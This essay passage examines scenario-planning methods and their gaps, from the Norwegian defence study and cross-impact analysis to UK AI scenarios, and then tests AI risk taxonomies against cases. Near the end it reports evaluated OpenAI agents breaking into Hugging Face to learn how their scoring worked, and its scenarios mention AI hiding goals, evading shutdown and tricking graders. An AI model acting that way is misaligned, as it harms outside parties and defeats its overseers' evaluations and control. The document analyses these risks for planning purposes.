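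Johansen recommends testing how the result changes when a judgement changes. If the group had accepted that a state could take the whole country and kept its other judgements, one configuration would have returned, in which a state seeks regime change by occupying all of Norway with large-scale force. It would fit under "strategic attack", which Johansen defines by the use of large-scale force. The list of classes would therefore stay the same, but the worst case within that class would be much worse.

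A less obvious judgement did more harm to the list. None of the 12 survivors has a state attacking infrastructure by non-military means, which Johansen defines as force used by people outside any recognised military. For example, a state might have a civilian crew cut undersea cables to win political concessions. Every other pair of values in that configuration appears in at least one survivor, so the group must have removed it by deciding that states do not use non-military force. Reversing that decision would restore two configurations, one with large-scale force and one with limited force. Neither fits any of the six classes, because "limited attack" requires military force and "terrorist attack" covers only networks and individuals. Johansen mentions that terrorists and criminals may act for a state, but a crew that cuts cables for money would then count as criminals seeking economic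 gain, and the description would omit the state's political goal.

### What Norwegian planners have said since

The original study had one clear success. FFI later pointed out that, about a year before Russia attacked Georgia in August 2008, the study had identified Russia as a possible military threat and as the only relevant actor for a strategic attack.

The classes stayed in use for a long time. The revision, *Scenario classes for force structure planning* (Johansen, 2022), dates the portfolio then in use to 2006. The report is dated 20 January 2022, five weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. FFI then revised the entire portfolio in 2022 and 2023, according to its annual defence analysis, *Forsvarsanalysen 2024*. The analysis concludes that Russia's attack on Ukraine has increased the threat from hybrid means (a mixture of military and non-military pressure), limited attacks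 and nuclear weapons.

Limited attack was already one of the six classes. Hybrid means are close to the configurations the 2006 group had removed, and the grid had no separate value for nuclear weapons. An FFI report on the lessons of Ukraine has sections on Russia's ability to carry out a strategic attack and on its use of hybrid warfare.

Recent warnings still concern limited attacks more than conquest. *General From Averøy Warns NATO Must Move Faster* (Teige, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Rolf Folland, Norway's representative on NATO's Military Committee, wrote in a 2 December article that Russia could try to seize allied territory in a limited attack. So the judgement that Russia could not occupy all of Norway may well have been correct, but the exclusion of non-military force by states looks less sound in hindsight.

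Any group can make it easier to notice when an exclusion no longer holds. Ritchey advises recording the reason for each judgement when it is made, because people soon forget. If the group also records the fact that the judgement depends on, such as the size of Russia's army, a later reader can check whether that fact is still true.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

A consistency check records only whether two values can hold together. Cross-impact balance analysis also records how strongly each value influences the other. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, of the University of Stuttgart, developed the method in 2001 and published a detailed description in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) states the method's rule formally.

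Experts first score how strongly each value promotes or hinders each value of every other dimension, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The analyst then takes one configuration and adds up the scores that each possible value receives from the rest of that configuration. The configuration is consistent if, in every dimension, the value it contains has the highest total or ties for it. In symbols, let zᵢ be the value of dimension i in the configuration, and let C(zᵢ → l) be the score for the effect of zᵢ on a value l of dimension j. The rule is that, for every dimension j and every value l that it could have instead:

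Σ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σ C(zᵢ → l), where both sums run over all the other dimensions i

An invented example has three dimensions with two values each. AI progress is fast or slow, the leading states are either rivals or cooperating, and rules on AI are strict or loose. In the table, each row shows how one value affects fast progress, rivalry and strict rules. Its effects on slow progress, cooperation and loose rules are the same numbers with the opposite signs.

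| Invented scores | Effect on fast progress | Effect on rivalry | Effect on strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +1 | +1 |
| Slow progress | | −1 | −1 |
| Rivalry | +2 | | −2 |
| Cooperation | −2 | | +2 |
| Strict rules | −1 | 0 | |
| Loose rules | +1 | 0 | |

The configuration "fast, rivalry, loose" is consistent because each of its values has the highest total in its dimension. Fast progress gets +2 from rivalry and +1 from loose rules, a total of +3, so slow progress gets −3. Rivalry gets +1 from fast progress and nothing from the rules, so its total is higher than cooperation's. Strict rules get +1 from fast progress, which alarms the public, and −2 from rivalry, which makes governments afraid of falling behind. That total is −1, so loose rules have the higher total, +1.

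Changing the rules to strict gives "fast, rivalry, strict". No two of these values contradict each other, so the configuration would pass a pairwise check. It fails here because strict rules still total −1 and loose rules total +1. Of the eight configurations, only "fast, rivalry, loose" and "slow, cooperation, strict" are consistent.

In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, and some of them influence one another. Two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other. This would be hard to notice by looking at the influences between pairs of people.

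The method's weakness for a map-maker is that "consistent" means stable, which is a much stronger condition than possible. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as a way to find "possible stable futures". In the invented example, "fast, cooperation, strict" fails because cooperation and strict rules both slow progress. But states could sign a treaty in 2031 while progress continued at its old speed for another two years, and a map of the world in 2032 would need a cell for that. Deleting the six inconsistent configurations would leave only the two stable ones, so the map would no longer be complete.

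Changing a single number can also change the result. If fast progress promoted strict rules by +3 instead of +1, perhaps because people expected a serious accident, "fast, rivalry, strict" would become consistent and "fast, rivalry, loose" would not.

### A gap in the emission scenarios

The method's best-known test on an existing set of scenarios used the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which the UN climate panel, the IPCC, published in 2000. The report contains four main storylines about how the world might develop. One of them, A1, is divided into three groups by whether the energy system relies on fossil fuels, on other sources or on a balance of the two. Another, A2, describes a fragmented world with a growing population and slower technological change.

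In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) broke the storylines into their elements, scored how the elements affect one another, and ranked a very large number of combinations by consistency. They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set underrepresented one type of highly carbon-intensive future.

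This is good evidence that listing combinations can reveal a gap that a team of experts overlooked. The IPCC had included a fossil-intensive group under A1, so these futures were underrepresented rather than absent. The ranking also depends on the scores used, and a consistent future isn't necessarily probable. How the scenarios compared with actual emissions is a separate question.

### What a grid can miss

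A pairwise check can't find a contradiction that needs three values. Suppose that a map has one dimension for how much paid work AI does, one for where people get their income, and one for poverty. Consider these three values:

- AI does nearly all paid work.
- People have no income except their own wages.
- Hardly anyone is poor.

Any two of these can hold together. If AI does the work and people have only their wages, most of them will be poor. If AI does the work and hardly anyone is poor, people must have another income. If people still have jobs, they can live on wages alone with hardly anyone poor. All three cannot be true at once, but the configuration survives a check of pairs because each pair is possible. Anyone could read the 12 surviving configurations in the Norwegian study to look for such cases, but nobody will read 40,000. Cross-impact balance analysis can catch some of these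 cases because it adds up the influences of all the other dimensions, but it also removes futures that are possible but unstable.

Dimensions may also depend on one another. Ritchey defends this against critics who want every dimension to be independent, because planning groups often need to discover clashes between dimensions. The Swedish bomb shelter study found its contradiction because one dimension came from a technical study and the other from a government programme. A grid with dependent dimensions can still be a partition, but multiplying probabilities as though the dimensions were independent gives wrong results. For example, if fast progress and rivalry each have a 50% chance and tend to occur together, the chance of both is more than 25%.

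Dependence between dimensions can also lead a group to remove too many configurations. Two dimensions may be related only because a third affects both. Groups new to the method tend to look for a conflict between every pair of dimensions, and Ritchey warns that they count the same constraint twice and eliminate configurations that could happen. He recommends first asking whether the two dimensions are directly connected, and leaving that part of the table open if they aren't.

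The simplest grid has two dimensions with two values each. Shell's first French scenarios, on gas supply and oil regulation, had this form. If the thresholds are sharp, every future falls into exactly one of the four cells, but the grid distinguishes futures only on those two dimensions. In a grid that crosses fast or slow progress with rivalry or cooperation, for example, extinction and a golden age could both fall under "fast, cooperation".

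Planners usually also write a story for each of the four cells, but the stories don't form a partition even when the cells do. The story for "fast, rivalry" might include a war over Taiwan and mass unemployment. A future with fast progress, rivalry, peace and plenty of jobs belongs in the same cell but is very different from the story. A reader who remembers the stories but forgets the cell definitions will greatly overestimate how much the map covers.

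### Futures that look like paradoxes

Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, object to requiring that scenarios be consistent. They argue that real developments are often paradoxical, so a method that removes contradictions will remove some futures that then happen. In an invented example, a planner might rule out the combination of "people trust AI less every year" and "people use AI more every year", but both could easily be true if employers require people to use AI.

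Ritchey's overview partly answers this objection. He tells groups to look for contradictions but stay open to strange combinations that at first seem impossible, because some of them are new ideas. This is sensible, but it depends on the group recognising which combinations deserve a second look. A better answer is to distinguish between kinds of exclusion. A true logical contradiction can't happen, so if a seemingly paradoxical combination does happen, someone had mistaken a surprising pair for an impossible one or had defined the values too loosely. The objection is therefore a strong reason to distrust empirical exclusions, and a stronger one to distrust a rule that keeps only stable configurations, but it is no reason to keep "only the largest cities" together with "everyone gets the same". Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe their check as removing scenarios that are "logically impossible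 or paradoxical", but only the logically impossible ones are safe to remove.

Some newer work no longer uses consistency as the main standard. *Polyscene* (2026) treats scenario planning as a search for a set of futures that differ from each other as much as possible. This helps a planner who wants to be surprised, but a diverse set can still have gaps.

### Language models as judges of consistency

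Both methods require many judgements, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can make them. *Generative-AI Pilot for Problem Spaces* (Garvey and Svendsen, 2024) describes an early pilot with ChatGPT. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out a whole cross-impact study of Germany's energy transition to 2050.

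The model simulated five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. It chose 15 dimensions with three values each, which gives more than 14 million configurations. It then gave 1,890 scores for how each value affects the values of every other dimension. The simulated experts had instructions to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly. Anyone can look up the argument behind a particular score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

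The model also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then ran the analysis many times with random changes to the scores, making the largest changes to those with the lowest confidence, and counted how often a configuration stayed consistent. This is a thorough version of the sensitivity test that Johansen recommends, and it shows which results depend on a few doubtful scores.

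Ross and Ross caution that even a consistent configuration may not make a coherent story. They also note that their method does not represent sudden shifts from one kind of system to another, which is a serious limitation for anyone mapping a transition. A single model plays all five experts, so a mistaken assumption can affect the whole panel, and the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers.

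A map-maker could instead use a model to challenge a human group's choices, by asking it for a realistic example of every pair the group has ruled out. If someone had asked the Norwegian group for an example of a state using non-military force, a cut cable might have been enough to make it reconsider ruling that pair out.

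## Cutting hundreds of combinations down to a few scenarios

Removing impossible configurations rarely leaves a list short enough to use. A grid with nine yes-or-no dimensions has 512 configurations. Ruling out half of them still leaves 256, and most planners want about five. They can either merge the configurations into classes or pick a few and drop the rest. The Norwegian study merged all 12 configurations that passed the check into six classes.

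Merging two cells of a partition keeps the map complete and non-overlapping, because every future that was in either cell is now in the merged cell and no other. Picking a few configurations and dropping the rest leaves gaps, because the futures in the dropped configurations no longer have a cell.

In an invented example, AI progress is fast or slow, the best systems are open to everyone or closed, and AI is safe or unsafe, which makes eight configurations. One planner merges them into three classes: "unsafe" (four configurations), "safe and open" (two) and "safe and closed" (two). Another picks three configurations: "fast, open, unsafe", "fast, closed, safe" and "slow, closed, safe". Both lists have three entries, but only the first covers all eight configurations. If AI turns out to be fast, closed and unsafe, the second planner has no scenario for it.

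Merging combinations loses detail. The "unsafe" class, for example, includes both slow and fast progress, and a plan that works for one may fail for the other.

Deleting a whole dimension also merges cells. Without "fast or slow", the eight cells become four, each containing two of the old ones. The map becomes less detailed but still covers every future.

### The UK government's first set

The British government's science advisers wrote five AI scenarios in 2023, in a hurry, for that November's AI Safety Summit. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the work drew on more than 70 experts and went through these steps:

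1. The team listed 27 uncertainties and clustered them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
2. It gave each of the five two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for 2030, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
3. It tested every outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

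The first step does more than merge cases, because each end of a dimension combines several conditions. "Higher use" means that AI is part of many daily activities, that governments and businesses ask for the public's views, and that people feel positive about AI. "Lower use" means the opposite on all three. A world where nearly everyone uses AI and resents it fits neither end, so the 32 combinations were not a partition even before the team removed any.

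In the last step, the experts voted on which scenarios to keep. Voting is an odd way to get a diverse set, because two similar scenarios can both be popular. The office's account of its method also doesn't list the 19 combinations it eliminated or the eight that lost the vote, so a reader who notices a missing future can't tell whether the experts thought it was incoherent or just less interesting.

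### What the five scenarios leave out

The office published a score from 1 to 5 for each scenario on each uncertainty, which makes the set easy to audit. A high access score means AI is widely available, often as open-source models, and a high safety score means AI is safe. The direction of the scores is easy to misread, because the office's list of extremes puts "more safe" on the same side as "lower capability".

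| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No scenario scores above 3 on global cooperation. One likely reason is that the office left out futures that were "largely benign or favourable". It wanted scenarios in which the UK government had not yet acted, so that officials could test policies against them, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would need policy. But a future with high cooperation could still be a bad one, for example if governments agreed on common rules that turned out to be wrong.

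The other gap is more serious. The set has no future in which a few companies keep very powerful AI to themselves and fail to control it, which is one of the outcomes that people worried about AI fear most. Both scenarios that combine high capability with tightly controlled access have high safety scores.

Access and safety move in opposite directions across the five scenarios. Safety is 1 or 2 where access is 5, and 4 or 5 where access is 1. An official who tested policies against these scenarios could easily conclude that open models are dangerous and corporate control is safe, but that pattern comes from the choice of scenarios. Sixteen of the 32 combinations are either closed and unsafe or open and safe, and the five scenarios cover none of them. Even if every score of 3 counts as both high and low, they cover only eight of the 32.

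### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the set. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that capabilities, investment and adoption had grown greatly since 2023 and that geopolitics had shifted. It kept the framework but made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. Public feeling is still part of adoption, but the descriptions of the scale's two ends no longer mention it, so a scenario can now score 5 on adoption and have large anti-AI protests.

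Six uncertainties, each with two extremes, would make 64 combinations. But the report describes elimination and voting only for the 2023 set, and presents the new scenarios mostly as rewrites of the old ones. It states that the new scenarios are neither mutually exclusive nor meant to be exhaustive.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
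|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from each scenario's headings. The annex that compares the two sets differs in one place, where it lists Slow Burn's access score as 2.

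Scores from the two years are not directly comparable, because the office reset the scales to what it considered plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 now means AI that is still substantially better than in 2026. The score for the old "Wild West" scenario fell from 3 to 1 because the new version describes a slowdown.

"Take-Off" fills the more serious gap by combining high capability, low access and low security. Its AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls access, and the leading system hides goals of its own while running critical infrastructure. The office says it lowered the old scenario's safety score from 4 to 1 to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately. The 2023 gap was therefore partly a scoring error, since the "Knife's Edge" summary already mentioned a system too general for anyone to evaluate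 fully.

"Augmented Growth" nominally fills the cooperation gap because it scores 5, the top of the scale, but a 5 now means less cooperation than it used to. In 2023 it meant that countries shared resources and aligned their regulations amid less conflict. In 2026 it means that they agree on standards while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. In the scenario, allies set the standards and other countries only partly comply. The report even gives universal support for safety standards as an example of a shock, something "we don't expect to happen". There is still no scenario in which the United States and China both sign and keep a treaty.

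The revision also left the set without a scenario in which open models outperform experts at nearly everything. To make room for "Augmented Growth", the office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into what became "Take-Off", on the grounds that the two overlapped. Both were about AI that behaves in ways its makers didn't intend, but one had an access score of 5 and the other a score of 1. The combined scenario got a 2. The only 2026 scenario with widely available frontier AI is now "Open Frontier", which is still alarming because it includes rogue systems that evade shutdown, but its capability score is only 1.

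The office could have seen the problem in the 2023 scores. Adding up the differences between two scenarios over all five scores gives a rough distance, from 0 to 20. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was 11 points from "Knife's Edge", or 8 with the corrected safety score, but only 5 from "Wild West". The office called its choice a merger, but in effect it picked one of the two scenarios. A true merger would have produced a class covering both, such as "highly capable and unsafe AI, whoever controls it".

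### From 512 combinations to five stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites the Norwegian study as a model, but it used a larger grid and published more of its reasoning. It began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest or what to put in a treaty, and kept nine that seemed neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

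This first cut merged combinations without ruling any out. If all 25 parameters are yes-or-no questions, they have more than 33 million combinations, and deleting 16 parameters groups these into 2⁹ = 512 cells. A single cell may now contain both worlds with mass unemployment and worlds without it.

The team then worked through pairs and triplets of values, discarding combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It explains four exclusions, each with a reason in words and a formula in ones and zeros. The table follows the formulas.

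| Excluded combination, according to the formula | Configurations out of 512 |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no scalable alignment | 128 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China, and no multilateral safety agreement | 64 |
| Powerful open models, and inadequate guardrails against misuse | 128 |
| Escalating US–China rivalry, and no automated AI research | 128 |

Together, the four exclusions remove 302 configurations, some of which fall under more than one exclusion, and leave 210. Comparing the reason, the formula and the definitions for each exclusion shows problems with three of the four.

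**Weak AI without alignment.** Automated AI research means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Scalable alignment means that somebody knows a method that reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work. The centre argues that alignment matters less if AI never automates research. That is a good reason to merge the "yes" and "no" cells for alignment in such worlds, but the formula deletes the "no" cells. Taken literally, the formula keeps worlds with weaker AI only if they have solved alignment, even though a world with neither breakthrough is the least surprising of the four possibilities. The centre's own stories don't match the formula. In "The Plateau", progress stalls and AI systems keep learning to trick the software that grades them.

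A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors. The US lead is "narrow" if the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. These two values conflict if the front-runner is American, which is the case most people think of first. They don't conflict if the front-runner is Chinese, because an American developer that is behind also counts as less than a year ahead. The exclusion therefore removes every future in which a Chinese company leads the world by at least a year and there is no treaty. The written reason for the exclusion instead describes a narrow lead as the US being ahead by *at least* a year. Under that definition the two values are compatible, and the exclusion has no basis.

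**Open models without misuse.** The centre chose to leave out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It calls them plausible but less relevant to policy, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. But the formula sets guardrails to 0, meaning they are *not* sufficient to prevent misuse, so it deletes the dangerous case the centre wanted to keep. Changing the 0 to a 1 would not quite fix this, because the definition covers guardrails in closed models and biological design tools, and neither value specifies whether anyone misuses an open model.

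The stated aim is questionable too. A government deciding whether to ban open models needs to know what it would lose by banning them if they turned out to be harmless, and a set of scenarios that shows only misuse can't help with that.

The fourth exclusion, an arms race without automated AI research, has a formula that matches its reason, but it is an empirical exclusion and a shaky one. The centre thinks governments would not make AI a national security priority without the explosive gains that automated research would bring. The definition of rivalry, however, only requires both governments to have launched big projects, for example with more than $10 billion of investment, to gain a decisive advantage. Governments can do that because they expect large gains, before seeing any. The United States started the Manhattan Project in 1942, three years before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb.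 If both powers spent heavily on AI and the technology then stalled, the outcome would fall into the deleted cells.

It is hard to know how much the errors in the formulas affected the result, because the centre didn't apply the formulas mechanically to the end. It grouped the remaining configurations around broad "world states" and asked whether changing one more parameter would alter the decisions a reader faces. If not, the variation didn't get its own scenario. That is an excellent rule for merging. But the centre also wanted no more than ten scenarios, and it concedes that some variations disappeared. It ended up with ten or so narratives that described particular worlds, but it didn't define which of the 210 configurations each one stood for.

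### What the endings put back

The published version, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, has five scenarios, each with alternative endings. Some endings restore futures that the filtering had removed or missed. Outside experts objected that an arms race need not end in open conflict, so that scenario now leads either to a hot war or to a long standoff between rival blocs. "The Plateau" ends either in "Decentralised Mayhem", where a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model and hackers use the result, or in "A Bright Winter", where open models spread and nothing terrible happens. "A Bright Winter" comes close to the future that the centre had set aside as less relevant. Whether it strictly counts depends on whether one of its open models took more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train, the centre's threshold for "powerful", and this is unclear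 from the story.

The endings don't cover all the possibilities, though they look like branches of a decision tree. The two endings of "The Plateau" differ in whether one company's enormous training run succeeds. In the ending where it succeeds, a rival soon releases an open model of similar ability and a crime wave follows. Neither ending covers the case where the run succeeds and the open model does little harm.

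Özcan and colleagues place their five scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, and note that neither axis is precisely defined. Readers have only this chart to work out where any other future belongs.

### Letting an algorithm choose

Operations researchers have tried to make the selection less arbitrary. One approach selects configurations that are as far apart as possible. In the simplest version, the distance between two configurations is the number of dimensions on which they differ, and a computer looks for the set with the greatest distances among those that pass a consistency check. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Olaf Tietje, 2005) proposed three methods, one of which was a distance measure.

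Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, used such a method to measure the diversity of the IPCC's well-known emission storylines and found that they could have been more diverse.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, point out that maximising distance may leave out some values altogether, even though the experts considered them plausible. They instead use a rule called set cover. Their program first finds the most consistent configurations, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 of them. It then looks for the smallest set of these that includes every value of every dimension at least once. If several sets are equally small, it picks the one whose least consistent member is the most consistent. They used the method to help Finland's emergency supply organisation choose scenarios.

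Set cover would have revealed one of the two gaps in the UK's 2023 scenarios, because high global cooperation was one of the ten extreme outcomes and no scenario had it. It would not have revealed the other gap, the missing combination of high capability, closed access and low safety, because each of those three values appears in at least one scenario. In a grid of yes-or-no dimensions, a scenario with "yes" everywhere and another with "no" everywhere are enough to include every value.

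A stricter rule is that every *pair* of values must appear together in at least one scenario. This sounds expensive, but for the UK's five uncertainties it takes only six scenarios, one more than the office used:

| | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Closed | Safe | Low | Low |
| B | High | Closed | Unsafe | High | Low |
| C | High | Open | Unsafe | Low | Low |
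| D | High | Closed | Safe | High | High |
| E | Low | Open | Unsafe | Low | High |
| F | Low | Open | Safe | High | High |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of their values. Scenario B is the missing future with powerful, closed and unsafe AI, and Scenario C matches "Unpredictable Advanced AI". If experts judged a pair of values to be impossible, the table would need adjusting. 26 of the 32 full combinations still have no scenario.

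### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

Scenario discovery, a different tradition, starts with a policy. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes how an algorithm looks for the conditions under which the policy could have unacceptable results. The analyst runs a simulation hundreds of times with different assumptions and marks the runs that turn out badly. The algorithm then searches for a "box", a set of ranges for a few of the assumptions, that contains many bad runs and few good ones. Each such box is a scenario. The most common algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side.

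Analysts judge a box by its coverage (the share of all bad runs that fall inside it), its density (the share of runs inside it that are bad) and how easy it is to explain. These goals conflict. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the software package EMA Workbench, reruns a 2010 example by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert in which 89 of 882 runs are bad. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them bad, so its density is 100%. But its coverage is only 51%, and describing it requires restrictions on six assumptions.

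*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that a rival algorithm, which partitions the whole space of assumptions into regions that don't overlap, often scores better on coverage and density. But studies have generally found the overlapping boxes more useful for policy, because the partition often has too many regions to interpret.

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016). They choose a few scenarios that expose a policy's weaknesses and also differ from one another. This seems like the right aim for AI, but scenario discovery and the methods derived from it depend on a simulation, and a simulation of the whole AI transition would have to assume answers to most of the questions that the map leaves open. A team without a simulation can still ask whether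 its plan would fail in each configuration, and make sure that the scenarios it writes include some of those failures.

### Why a handful is still worth having

People find it hard to compare many different scenarios, so Seeve and Vilkkumaa recommend writing stories for only about three to five. Using fewer scenarios also saves work, since testing ten policies takes 320 assessments with 32 configurations but 50 with five scenarios. And more scenarios don't always add much. Carlsen and Talebian reviewed existing scenario sets and found fairly good diversity, but raised the possibility of a trade-off between covering more futures and avoiding redundant scenarios.

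A few well-chosen scenarios are better than one. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) found that strategies designed for several scenarios, selected for relevance and diversity, held up better when conditions changed than strategies designed for a single reference scenario.

Users also shorten the list themselves. Britain's health department assumed high AI capability and used only three of the five 2026 scenarios: "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". None of these scores above 3 on distribution and access. The department therefore had no scenario in which hospitals run on cheap open models as good as the best closed ones, although one of its main questions was whether the health service would come to depend on particular suppliers.

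A planner can have both a complete map and a short list of stories. The safer order is to merge the combinations into perhaps five or six classes with written definitions, and only then pick one combination from each class and write its story. That combination should come from the part of the class where the plan is most likely to fail. Events will depart from all the stories, but the planner can still use the definitions to tell which class the world is in. If a plan succeeds in one part of a class and fails in another, the class needs to be split.

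## Checking lists of AI risks for overlaps and gaps

Many planners take a published list of AI risks and plan for each item on it instead of building a grid. Most of these lists sort causes of harm, which tend to overlap. Before relying on a list, a planner should check how often its categories overlap and what they leave out.

### A test for any list

Anyone can test a list with a colleague and a set of cases:

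1. Write down the question that the categories answer, such as "Who meant to do harm?" If no single question fits them all, expect overlaps.
2. Fix the set of cases before sorting any of them. Real incidents, published stories and invented cases are all suitable, but some should come from people who had no part in writing the list.
3. Have two people work separately. For each case, they write down every category that fits, using only the written definitions.
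4. Count the cases that fit two or more categories, the cases that fit none, and the cases on which the two people disagree.

If a case fits two categories, the list needs either a rule that assigns it to the first category it matches or a separate category for the combination. The list has a gap if a case fits no category. Disagreement about where a case belongs usually means that a definition is vague.

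The share of cases on which two people agree can make a list look better than it is. If most cases fall into one category, they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for cases where each person picks one category, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people agree on 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. Both put half the cases in one category, 30% in another and 10% in each of two more. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 36% of cases, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

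A language model can take the place of the second person. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses one to rate real incidents for 13 kinds of harm, and the initiative reports that the model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two human experts' ratings match each other. The tracker rates one incident at a time, so it doesn't capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. A tester who uses only incidents as cases will miss these harms too.

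### Three lists and six cases

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's list, which has four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
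- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

They chose these areas because each calls for different countermeasures, but warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example of a mixed case is a misaligned AI system that gets a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it called the third area "accidents", a word that many people would also apply to misalignment.

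In an older list from the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023) named four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They described the causes as, respectively, intentional, structural, accidental and internal to the AI. They expected severe malicious use to make the other risks more likely, and included a section on how the four are connected. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki used four very similar pathways and noted that they can interact.

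The third list has the most official standing, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread use of AI across society. They too call their categories "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Some gaps are deliberate. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

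All three groups of authors therefore admit that their categories overlap or interact, but none counts how often. The table below applies their definitions to six cases, one of which is real. In that case, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 OpenAI agents under evaluation joined a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

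| Case | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers use a chatbot to attack a power grid | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Misalignment | Rogue AIs; organisational risks | Malfunctions |
| Someone releases an AI agent with orders to escape all human control | Misuse; misalignment | Malicious use; rogue AIs | Malicious use; malfunctions |
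| The head of an AI company uses its obedient AI to seize power | None | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| People hand decisions to AI, little by little, until they can't take them back | Structural risks | AI race, if competition drives it | Systemic risks |
| An AI system running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair | Mistakes | Organisational risks | Malfunctions |

The break-in fits misalignment on DeepMind's list because the agents attacked an outside company, apparently knowing that OpenAI did not intend it. It may not also fit structural risks, even though hundreds of agents took part, because that category excludes harm that one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented, and better controls at OpenAI might have prevented the break-in.

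The break-in fits two of Hendrycks and colleagues' categories. The agents' pursuit of a score at other people's expense resembles proxy gaming, which belongs under rogue AIs. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, and the failure to isolate them belongs under organisational risks. A company that recorded only the first cause might fund alignment research without fixing the isolation in its test environment.

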